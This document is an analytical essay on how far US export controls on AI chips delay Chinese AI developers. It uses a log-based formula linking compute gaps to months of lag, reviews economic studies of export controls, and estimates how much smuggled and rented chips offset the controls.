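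Counting only the final training run makes the opposite error. DeepSeek reported that the final run for its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. But SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The $5.6 million excludes the experiments DeepSeek used to decide how to do the final run.

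Experiments take most of the compute at AI companies, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). This is also true of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai). Epoch found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as those two companies combined. A tenfold gap is therefore a reasonable first estimate for a smaller Chinese developer, though the gap may be narrower for giants such as Alibaba.

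### The formula

Suppose the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year. A follower has 1/*R* as much as the frontier has today. The frontier was at the follower's level *t* years ago, where *g* to the power *t* equals *R*. Solving for *t* and converting to months gives:

months lost = 12 × ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

With *R* = 10 and *g* = 12, the delay is 12 × 2.303 / 2.485, or about 11 months. If efficient methods let the follower recover a factor of three, *R* falls to 3.3 and the delay to about 6 months.

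Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the chip gap, large differences in chips become fairly small differences in time. At this pace, a 31-fold gap delays the follower by 17 months and a 4-fold gap by 7. Narrowing the gap by a factor of three shortens the delay by about five months, wherever the follower starts.

The formula makes strong assumptions. It assumes that effective compute alone determines capability and that the frontier grows steadily. It also treats *R* and *g* as separate, though they probably aren't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help more as training runs get larger. In his invented example, one method saves about 10% in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A company with fewer chips would gain less from the same discovery, so its gap in effective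 compute would be wider than its gap in chips.

### Current estimates of the frontier's speed

The growth factor *g* combines two trends, more computing power and better methods. CSIS cites early estimates from Epoch AI of 4.6 times a year for computing power and 3 times for methods, which multiply to 13.8, close to the illustrative 12.

Newer data suggest that computing power is growing more slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) puts the growth of the total stock at 3.3 times a year since 2022. A leading developer's supply could grow faster than either rate if the developer takes a rising share of the chips.

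The efficiency trend is much less certain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of publicly known training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But the training runs were tiny and used only published methods, so they would miss companies' secret methods and gains that appear at large scale. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside the companies.

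| Assumption about the frontier | *g* | Gap of 10 | Gap of 10, factor of 3 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 12 | 11 months | 6 months |
| Epoch's early estimates (4.6 × 3) | 13.8 | 11 months | 6 months |
| Recent chip sales, same efficiency gains (2.5 × 3) | 7.5 | 14 months | 7 months |
| Recent chip sales, Patel and Han's gains (2.5 × 1.9) | 4.7 | 18 months | 9 months |
| Recent chip sales, rumoured gains (2.5 × 10) | 25 | 9 months | 4 months |

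The formula can also be used to convert a lag in months into a compute gap. The best Chinese models trailed by about six months in the first eight months of 2026, which at *g* = 12 corresponds to about a 3.5-fold gap in effective compute. We can't determine from this calculation whether the leading Chinese developers have much more than a tenth of the frontier's compute or are making up most of the difference through efficiency.

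### What China would have had

The formula gives the lag that a compute gap causes. It gives the delay that export controls cause only if *R* compares the compute China has with the compute it would have had without the controls. Using the American advantage for *R* assumes that China would otherwise have had as much compute as the United States, which probably overstates the effect of the controls.

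IFP's scenarios allow a rough estimate of the delay from refusing to sell B30As in 2026. In the scenarios where sales to China don't take chips away from American buyers, China would get almost eight times as much new compute with the sales as without them (31 ÷ 4). At *g* = 12, that is a delay of about 10 months.

Counting the chips already installed halves the answer. Suppose the United States started the year with five times China's capacity and grew its own 3.3 times, Emberson's figure. If China started with 1 unit, it would end the year with about 1.4 units without imports and 3.9 with B30A sales. The sales would multiply its year-end capacity by 2.8, a difference of 5 months. If China smuggled in 4% of American output without the sales, it would have 2 units, and the difference would shrink to about 3 months. These figures depend on IFP's production forecasts, but they show that "31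 times" can easily mean a delay of only a few months.

Some estimates are much longer. McGuire estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China at least a two-to-three-year boost in computing power, because China would not otherwise produce that much in a year until 2028 or 2029. He is measuring the boost against China's own slow production schedule. On his figures, the sale would raise China's new compute from less than 3% of Nvidia's output to about 12%, at least a fourfold increase. The formula converts a fourfold increase to 7 months, even before counting the chips already installed.

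Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper on DeepSeek in early 2025, thought the controls might have had a much larger effect. He considered it "entirely possible" that China would already have been ahead of the United States without them. He argued that before October 2022, leading Chinese firms were producing more AI patents, publishing nearly as many highly cited papers and spending nearly as much on data centres. If he is right, the controls delayed China by more than the whole observed lag, because China would have been ahead without them.

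Allen's counterfactual holds only if China would have bought far more chips than it used to. Nvidia got about a quarter of its revenue from China before the controls, and in IFP's scenario with that share the United States still gets four times as much new compute as China. China pulls ahead only in the most aggressive scenario. Allen could reply that the old share is a poor guide, because Chinese companies would have joined the global rush for chips after ChatGPT. McGuire does find that American cloud companies now outspend Chinese ones on data centres by seven to one, and he attributes most of the difference to the chip shortage. But American spending also rose sharply for reasons unrelated to China, so near-equal budgets before 2022 are weak evidence of what the budgets would be now. China might have led without the controls, but Allen's evidence doesn't show that this was likely.

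Statements by Chinese companies support a smaller but real effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that American restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. CSIS interprets this as the penalty for training on the H800 instead of the unrestricted H100. At *g* = 12, a factor of two to four equals about 3 to 7 months. According to McGuire, DeepSeek again described computing power as its main constraint in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Executives whose models trail have a motive to blame the hardware, but these complaints fit the compute figures.

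### Whether better methods can close a tenfold gap

Efficiency gains help a follower catch up only if they help it more than they help the leader. If both sides adopt the same technique and benefit equally, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. Epoch AI argues on this basis that efficiency probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the compute.

A company that is short of chips has a strong reason to look for savings and could try to out-invent its richer rivals. Risky training runs that fail also cost it less, because its runs are smaller. DeepSeek has produced real advances this way. But developers need compute to test ideas, especially to check that they still work in large runs, and the leading companies also pay far more for talent. According to one Epoch estimate, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.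 Many of the most important inventions, including the first reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute.

Copying looks easier. A small group of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps improving its own models. Leaders can also copy followers, particularly when they publish their methods and models, as DeepSeek does.

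Training on a stronger model's outputs helps the follower. Epoch's author guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap by "several times" without closing it, which is roughly the factor of three in the worked example.

The author considers these conclusions tentative because much of the evidence is patchy, the estimates for different models measure different kinds of savings, and a big enough breakthrough in methods could overturn the argument. He also only "weakly" guesses that the overall compute gap between the two countries has stayed about the same, since good data exist for training runs but not for companies' total budgets.

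A result from September 2026 strengthens the doubts. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how Magic, a small developer, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, for around $500,000. A base model has been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Evidently, a company doesn't need a huge cluster to achieve savings of more than tenfold. Magic compared its model with open models, though, because nobody outside the leading American companies can test their base models in this way. If those companies already have similar methods, Magic has caught up with their efficiency but still has far fewer chips. The result shows that DeepSeek had a lot of room to improve, so we should be less confident that Chinese developers are near the limit of what efficiency can do for them.

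### When the frontier speeds up

The faster the frontier moves, the fewer months a given chip gap translates into, because the leader was at the follower's level more recently. The formula accounts for this through *g*, and new data from OpenAI suggest the effect could be large.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly each one predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, 7.1 times as fast. A follower whose base model has a loss 0.02 higher than the frontier's would be 11 months behind at the old pace but a month and a half behind at the new one.

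Dividing every estimate of delay by seven would be a mistake. If equal falls in loss took equal multiples of effective compute, and effective compute at the frontier now grows 12 times a year, it would have grown only 1.4 times a year before. That may be close to what happened to OpenAI's pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that its loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most progress came from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the recent drop in loss is catching up and won't continue.

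The measure has other weaknesses. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of how the company measured loss, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set was small. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, and notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error.

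METR's estimate for Anthropic is a better basis for adjusting the formula because it covers AI progress as a whole. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If frontier progress that used to take twelve months now takes six, ln(*g*) doubles and every figure in the table above halves. A tenfold gap then delays the follower by between five and six months instead of 11, or by about three months if the follower recovers a factor of three.

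The calculations above assume a fixed gap, but the gap may widen as the frontier speeds up. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI doing some of the research. The companies with the most chips can run the most AI researchers. An Epoch AI author thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the chip gap stays the same. If *R* rose from 10 to 100 while the frontier's pace doubled, the follower would still be 11 months behind.

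### The case that scale matters less

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argued for looser chip controls because scaling seemed to have "hit a wall". It said that bigger training runs were producing only modest improvements, models from different companies were becoming interchangeable, and most future progress would come from useful applications. It also cited Zhipu's GLM-5, which had similar coding abilities to American tools and relied entirely on Chinese chips. If extra compute adds little capability, denying chips delays China only slightly and deprives American companies of their largest foreign market.

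The strongest evidence for this view came in 2025, when OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still got a better model. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI did so by expanding the later stages of training, where it could make faster progress than with another huge pretraining run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that companies then lacked the computing power to scale up pretraining while also running experiments and serving users. Companies that have to ration compute among three profitable uses still need more of it.

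Events since February have also gone against the premise. OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply that same month, and Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's capability index in November, above the earlier trend. The GLM-5 part of the Brookings argument holds up better, since good Chinese models clearly can run on Huawei's chips. But chips described as Chinese may contain Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory from stockpiles, in which case they don't show what China could do once the stockpiles run out.

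### Why the effects arrive late

Chips bought before a ban keep working after it. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s by mid-2022, and Chinese companies bought about 790,000 A800s and H800s before Washington banned their sale to China in October 2023, according to CSIS. IFP finds that developers have used each recent generation of chips for frontier training for roughly four years, so an H800 delivered in 2023 could still be training leading models in 2027. This is why Allen read DeepSeek's success in early 2025 as a delayed effect of gaps in the first rules, and expected the controls to matter more in future.

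A stockpile loses value quickly, however, when everyone else keeps buying. If total capacity grows 3.3 times a year, a country that matches its rival today and then gets no more chips will have about a third of the rival's computing power after one year and less than a tenth after two.

Under the formula, if the frontier grows 12-fold a year and a follower with no new chips grows 3-fold through better methods alone, the gap between them quadruples each year and the follower falls almost seven months further behind. China's measured lag did not grow like that between 2023 and August 2026, so Chinese developers must have either kept adding compute at close to the American pace or improved their methods much faster than American developers. The first seems more likely, given how many H20s and other modified chips they could buy for most of that time.

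Loosening the rules also takes time to have an effect. Trump announced in December 2025 that China could buy H200s, but Brookings reported that none had been delivered by late February because American security reviews were continuing and China had not settled its own import rules. A model trained on those chips would come months after they arrived.

Controls on chipmaking tools take the longest to have an effect, because they leave a country's existing factories running and reduce the chips it can make years later. The Dutch government had blocked SMIC from getting an extreme ultraviolet machine, but SMIC still made fairly advanced 7-nanometre chips in 2022 by passing older machines over the same silicon several times. It has stayed at about that level since, while TSMC has advanced. McGuire sees the result in Huawei's published plans, which include nothing better than the H200 until the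 end of 2027. Huawei's stock of TSMC dies has delayed the effect further. The shortage should be most severe once those dies are gone and frontier training runs need far more chips than older factories can supply. CSIS estimates that GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train, and cites projections that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030.

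## Studies that compare controlled and uncontrolled firms

Economists have estimated the effects of American export controls on Chinese firms by comparing affected firms with similar unaffected ones. The controls sharply cut imports of the restricted goods, and firms that the US government restricts by name seem to shrink. Whether controls also make Chinese firms innovate more depends on the type of control and how researchers measure innovation. None of these studies gives a delay in months.

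### Difference-in-differences

Comparing a firm before and after a control can be misleading. Huawei's research and development (R&D) spending rose by 23% in the three years after Washington restricted the company in 2019, but it had risen by 70% between 2015 and 2018 (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025, *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*).

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a treated group with the change in a similar untreated group. Suppose the United States controls one kind of machine tool but not another. Firms that import the controlled tool file 20 patents in the year before the control and 30 two years after it starts. Firms that import the other tool go from 16 to 22. Then:

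effect = (30 − 20) − (22 − 16) = 4 patents

A before-and-after comparison would attribute all 10 extra patents to the control. Comparing the two groups only at the end would attribute 8 to it, although the groups differed by 4 before it began.

The method assumes that without the control, both groups would have gained the same number of patents, here 6, even if they started at different levels. If the controlled firms would have gained 10 anyway, the control had no effect and the estimate of 4 is wrong.

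An event study repeats the subtraction for every year, always relative to the year before the control:

| Year relative to the control | Controlled group | Uncontrolled group | Gap | Change in gap since year −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 23 | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| +1 | 27 | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| +2 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 4 |

The zero in year −2 means the groups were moving together before the control, but it can't rule out a boom that started at the same time as the control and helped one group more.

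CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries. Those affected by the October 2022 controls raised their R&D spending by 68% over the next two years, compared with 27% at the others. The affected companies were also the ones selling chips and equipment for AI data centres, and the AI boom began within weeks of the rules. CSIS suggests that the boom explains the larger increase, so the comparison is poor evidence that losing Chinese customers made these companies spend more on research.

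### The 2007 China Rule

An older American rule allows a cleaner comparison. In June 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. American exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a product was meant for military use, and many avoided the legal risk by not selling at all. The draft rule had covered 77 product categories, but after public comments and a review, officials dropped 18 and controlled the other 59.

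*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two groups of Chinese firms. The treated firms had imported at least one controlled product before 2007. The comparison firms had imported at least one dropped product and no controlled ones. The data cover about 10,000 firms between 2000 and 2013, and the calculation allows for lasting differences between firms and for changing conditions in each county.

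The treated firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the comparison firms. Their total imports of those goods fell by 55.4%, so suppliers in other countries replaced only part of the lost US imports.

The same firms also increased their R&D spending by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Their patents on controlled technologies rose by 65.1% and their other patents by 41.6%, which suggests that the firms were not just trying to copy the missing parts. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patents on the controlled technologies, but their other patents did not clearly rise.

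The percentage increases in patenting are large partly because the firms filed few patents to begin with. Before 2007, about 12% of the firms applied for a patent in a typical year, and the 41.3% increase is roughly one extra application per firm every ten years. Applications from suppliers quadrupled, which is about seven extra a year for every hundred suppliers. Percentage changes are also less reliable when most firms file nothing. The share of firms applying for any patent is a more reliable measure, and it rose by 2.8 percentage points.

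In the event study, R&D and patenting at treated and comparison firms showed no sign of diverging before 2007, which supports the idea that the rule caused the increase. Liu and colleagues also matched each treated firm with a comparison firm of similar size, growth and research record. The patent results remained significant, but the rise in R&D spending did not. With a third method, which reweighted the comparison firms to fit the treated firms' earlier path, the rise in R&D spending was significant but the rise in total patents was not. Patents on the controlled technologies and the number of active inventors rose significantly under all three methods. The result for these patents is safer than the one for inventors, because the share of firms with any such patents also rose significantly each time.

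Officials chose which 18 products to drop by looking first at military usefulness, then at how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold the same thing. Electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors, was one of the two largest categories among the controlled products but not among the dropped ones. If Chinese electronics firms were about to become more inventive anyway, the comparison would wrongly attribute this to the rule. Liu and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for each industry's trade and tariffs, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

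Critics of today's controls now cite the 2007 result. Blanding and Wen (2026) warn in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* that restrictions "can spur breakthroughs that sanctions aim to stop". Wen co-wrote the 2007 study, but it measured spending, inventors and patent applications, which leaves open whether the extra research led to breakthroughs or lasting technical progress. The treated firms' sales fell by 3.4%, and a firm that has to reinvent a part it used to buy can file more patents while falling behind.

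### Firms that Washington restricts by name

The Entity List is the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of organisations that American companies generally can't sell to without a licence. It includes more than a thousand Chinese organisations. Licence applications for sales to most of the Chinese firms on it face a presumption of denial.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) followed 149 Chinese firms between 2012 and 2024. Washington added these firms to its export control list in different years, so the study compared each newly listed firm only with firms that were not on the list at that point. This kept firms already under restriction out of the untreated group.

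Over the five years after listing, firms' revenue was on average 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33% lower and total assets 36% lower. The revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, although only firms listed before 2020 have five years of data. Listing had no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, which indicates whether a firm can cover its debts, so the firms appear to have shrunk without becoming insolvent.

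The solvency result partly reflects how the sample was chosen. Albertson and colleagues included only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, so firms that collapsed quickly are missing, a limitation they acknowledge. The 149 firms are only about an eighth of the Chinese firms on the list, and the rest may have fared differently.

The reason a ban on buying American parts should cut a firm's revenue so much is less obvious. Without the parts, the firm's products may get worse, or it may be unable to make enough products. Customers may also leave because they see a listed firm as risky. Albertson and colleagues can't separate these explanations. Losing customers this way would matter much less for AI capability, because a developer could still train good models if it had chips and money.

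The evidence on innovation by listed firms is mixed. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compared firms that joined the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms that had similar patent records. Listed firms filed 9.9% fewer patents. The fall was 14.0% when each patent was weighted by how often later patents cited it, so the quality of the firms' patents seems to have fallen too.

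Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025) find that the decline came "primarily" from firms that had worked with American inventors before being listed. In an earlier version, they wrote "entirely". The firms seem to have suffered mainly from losing American colleagues, so the result is a poor guide to the chip controls, which mainly deprive Chinese developers of hardware. Firms with large patent collections of their own also lost less, and the leading Chinese AI developers may be more like those firms.

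Hayakawa and Yang studied manufacturing and information technology firms on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges between 2015 and 2022. They found no rise or fall in innovation, and no significant change in R&D spending, among firms placed on an export control list. Government subsidies to these firms rose by about 23%, which may have helped to keep their research going. Firms that still had some chance of getting licences built up inventories, presumably in case the rules tightened.

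### Why the results differ

| Study | Type of control | Years studied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Products | 2000–2013 | R&D up 49%, patents up 41% |
| Albertson and colleagues | Named firms | 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, employment down 33% |
| Cao and colleagues | Named firms | 2006–2021 | Patents down 10%, or 14% weighted by citations |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Named firms | 2015–2022 | No significant change in R&D |

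A product control cuts a firm off from particular inputs, but the firm can still buy other American goods, work with American inventors and sell to customers who may not know about the control. A firm on the Entity List loses access to nearly all American goods at once, and its reputation suffers. The two measures probably affect research differently.

The period also matters, because in 2007 Chinese firms were becoming more integrated with the American technology system, and those cut off from one product could still learn from American partners and suppliers. Most firms on the Entity List were added after 2018, during a trade war. By then the Chinese government was subsidizing firms to offset the restrictions, and American partners had more reason to avoid them.

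Some of the studies disagree only because they measure different things. A firm can lose half its revenue and keep filing patents, so Albertson's results don't contradict a rise in innovation. Several earlier studies found that listing raises "R&D intensity", which is R&D spending divided by total assets or sales, but this ratio can rise without any increase in research. Hayakawa and Yang found in their main comparison that listed firms' assets fell by about 6% while R&D hardly changed. If a firm spends 5 million yuan on R&D and its assets fall from 100 million to 94 million, its R&D intensity rises from 5% to 5.3%. This effect could explain some of the reported increases in innovation, but not the increases in patent counts.

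Chinese patents are a better measure than sceptics might expect. *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2026) examined almost 14 million Chinese patent publications. As the number of Chinese patents rose in technologies the US Defense Department considers critical, their quality did not fall relative to American patents. But frontier AI developers keep many of their methods secret and publish others, so patents are probably a less useful measure for them than for machine-tool makers.

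Comparing whole fields of technology gives a weaker result than Liu's. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares restricted fields with unrestricted ones and finds that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40%. Local applications did not fall significantly, but there was also no surge of the kind that the strongest claims about induced innovation would predict.

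The studies agree most about suppliers. Liu and colleagues found the sharpest response among Chinese makers of the controlled goods. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in fields that supply technology to the restricted ones, and a decline in the fields that use it. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, also found that firms that supply restricted sectors became more productive and did more original research, while the restricted firms and their customers became less profitable and less innovative.

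In AI, the suppliers are China's makers of chips, memory and chipmaking tools, and the customers are its AI developers. The controls may therefore be speeding up Chinese chipmaking research while holding back the developers that need chips now. If so, induced innovation would shorten the delay more in later years than it has so far. Han and colleagues also warn that self-sufficiency is expensive. Chinese firms in sectors less connected to American technology filed more patents, but their profits, productivity and market value fell.

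### Studies of the chip controls themselves

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) applies difference-in-differences to monthly trade data from 2017 to August 2024, comparing exports of controlled chips and equipment to China with exports that the semiconductor restrictions did not affect. American chip exports to China fell by 21%. Exports of chipmaking equipment from other producing countries rose by 66.2% on average, so Chinese chipmakers were evidently buying more tools abroad.

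The 21% figure is a poor measure of how much AI computing power China lost. The trade categories include many chips that the rules never restricted. If sales of those chips held steady, a large fall in sales of the best AI chips could reduce the total only slightly.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked at software developers instead. They used data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can "fork" a project, which means making a personal copy to use or change. They counted forks of projects related to large language models around four dates. Three were chip-control announcements, in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The fourth was the August 2022 signing of the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidised American chipmaking.

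After these dates, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese series (one extra fork every seven weeks) and by 0.012 in the American one (one about every 83 weeks). Jin and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about chips and foreign models made open models more attractive to Chinese developers, though they claim only an association.

The study's biggest weakness is how it classified developers as Chinese or American. It did not have each developer's location, so it used the time of day, counting forks made before 18:00 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub records times in UTC, so the "Chinese" period includes most of the working day in India and Europe and the whole morning in New York.

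These hours make up three quarters of the day, so 75% of a rise spread evenly around the clock would count as Chinese. The Chinese series accounted for about 92% of the increase, so a uniform worldwide rise can't explain the whole result, although a surge of interest from India or Europe could.

Other events also fell close to the policy dates. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of those dates, and Chinese programmers had good reason to copy language-model projects that month regardless of US policy. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model projects with other software, which controls for general changes in GitHub use but not for a surge of interest in language models.

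They also report that Chinese researchers published more, relative to Americans, on ways to save computing power after October 2022. This may not show that the controls encouraged efficiency. The comparison uses the number of papers on efficiency, not their share of all AI papers, so the general growth of Chinese AI research could produce the same pattern.

### Why none of them gives a date

These studies measure trade, revenue, spending, patents, papers and forks, but not when a Chinese developer reached a given capability. No reliable method converts 49% more R&D at a machinery importer into an earlier date for a language model, or 58% less revenue into a later one.

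A good study of AI developers would face a further problem, because difference-in-differences removes whatever affects both groups equally. If Beijing responded to the controls by subsidising every Chinese AI company, Chinese models would arrive sooner, but a comparison of controlled and uncontrolled Chinese firms would miss that effect.

Competition between the groups creates the opposite error. Suppose a restricted developer loses ten good researchers to an unrestricted rival. The comparison shows a gap of twenty researchers, but China has lost none, and the rival may now release the better model. Albertson and colleagues used data on about 115,000 unlisted firms, so a few rivals' gains would hardly change their average. In a comparison of the few companies that build China's best models, such gains could dominate the result.

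There is also no good comparison group inside China, because the October 2022 controls applied to every Chinese AI developer. The November 2026 rule on rented chips has a size threshold, which might allow a better comparison once enough models have come out.

Researchers who study a whole country sometimes build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of countries that the policy did not affect (called donors). They choose weights that make the average track the treated country before the policy, then use the average to estimate what would have happened without the policy.

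China has no good donors. Britain, France, Canada, Israel and South Korea all have capable AI researchers, but their AI industries are far smaller. The weights are normally positive and add up to one, so their weighted average can't be larger than the biggest of them. Including the United States would fix the size problem, but the synthetic China would then largely follow OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies researchers measure China's lag against. The controls have also affected possible donors, for instance by increasing sales of Japanese and European chipmaking equipment.

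Even with suitable countries, researchers would have almost no earlier data to match, because Epoch AI's model scores begin only after the controls did. Large language models were so new before the controls that many different mixtures of countries could fit China's short record, and each mixture could give a different date for when China's later models would have arrived without controls.

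## How workarounds and side effects change the estimate

Smuggled and rented chips had roughly doubled the computing power available to Chinese developers by 2026, which shortened the delay from American chip controls by about three months. The controls have a much smaller effect on AI as a whole and probably speed it up, because chips that China can't buy tend to go to American companies. This may have brought the world frontier forward by up to a month.

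Converting denied chips into months gives a gross delay, which is the delay if a ban worked perfectly and nobody else changed their plans. Then:

net delay = gross delay − leakage ± displacement

Leakage is the part of the effect undone by smuggling, rented chips, distillation or substitutes. Displacement occurs when slowing one developer or country speeds up another, which can also affect the first in turn.

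Here is an example in which every number is invented. A country that trails the leader would have 100 units of computing power under free trade, and a ban cuts this to 20. It smuggles in 10 units and rents 20 abroad, which brings it to 50. Its developers also train on the leader's outputs more than they otherwise would, which makes each unit worth 1.25. Meanwhile the leader buys the denied chips and reaches new capabilities half a month sooner. The follower copies the leader, so it gains 0.3 months from this too. If the frontier's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the account in months is:

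| Invented example | Follower's frontier | World frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Gross delay | 7.8 | 0 |
| Smuggled and rented chips | −4.4 | 0 |
| Extra distillation | −1.1 | 0 |
| Displacement | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Net delay | 2.0 | −0.5 |

The world frontier has no gross delay because the follower was behind anyway.

Converting each leak into months separately and adding the results gives the wrong total, because the number of months depends on the logarithm of computing power. The 10 smuggled units save 2.0 months if we count them first, but only 1.1 months if we count them after the rented ones.

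### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains. Two cases make up almost 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, reporters found that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch discounted the figure for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then scaled the result up to 530,000,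 assuming that police and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling.

The second method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers in banned chips by the number each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who smuggle without a dealer, giving an estimate of 700,000. Epoch's final figure combines the estimates from both methods.

The first method depends most on the detection rate, which Epoch chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch says it can't tell from the evidence whether the true rate is nearer 10% or 80%. Earlier estimates don't help much because they aren't independent. The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025, and Epoch's dealer method also borrows from it.

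Customs records are better used as a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. A gap this large on a single route is consistent with smuggling of hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, though two countries' trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons.

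Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Adding another 660,000 multiplies that total by 1.55, which is equivalent to about two months. Epoch's low and high estimates give one month and four months.

Smuggling has not ended the shortage. By late October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Chinese companies would hardly pay that much if they could easily get the chips another way.

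### Rented chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. Tan (2026) gives examples in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a cloud company in Japan $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips. American law even allowed Chinese companies to rent chips inside the United States, though Tan thinks they mostly preferred other countries, where the US government would find it harder to monitor them.

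Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres. Tan says they seem to have relied mainly on rented chips for their most advanced models.

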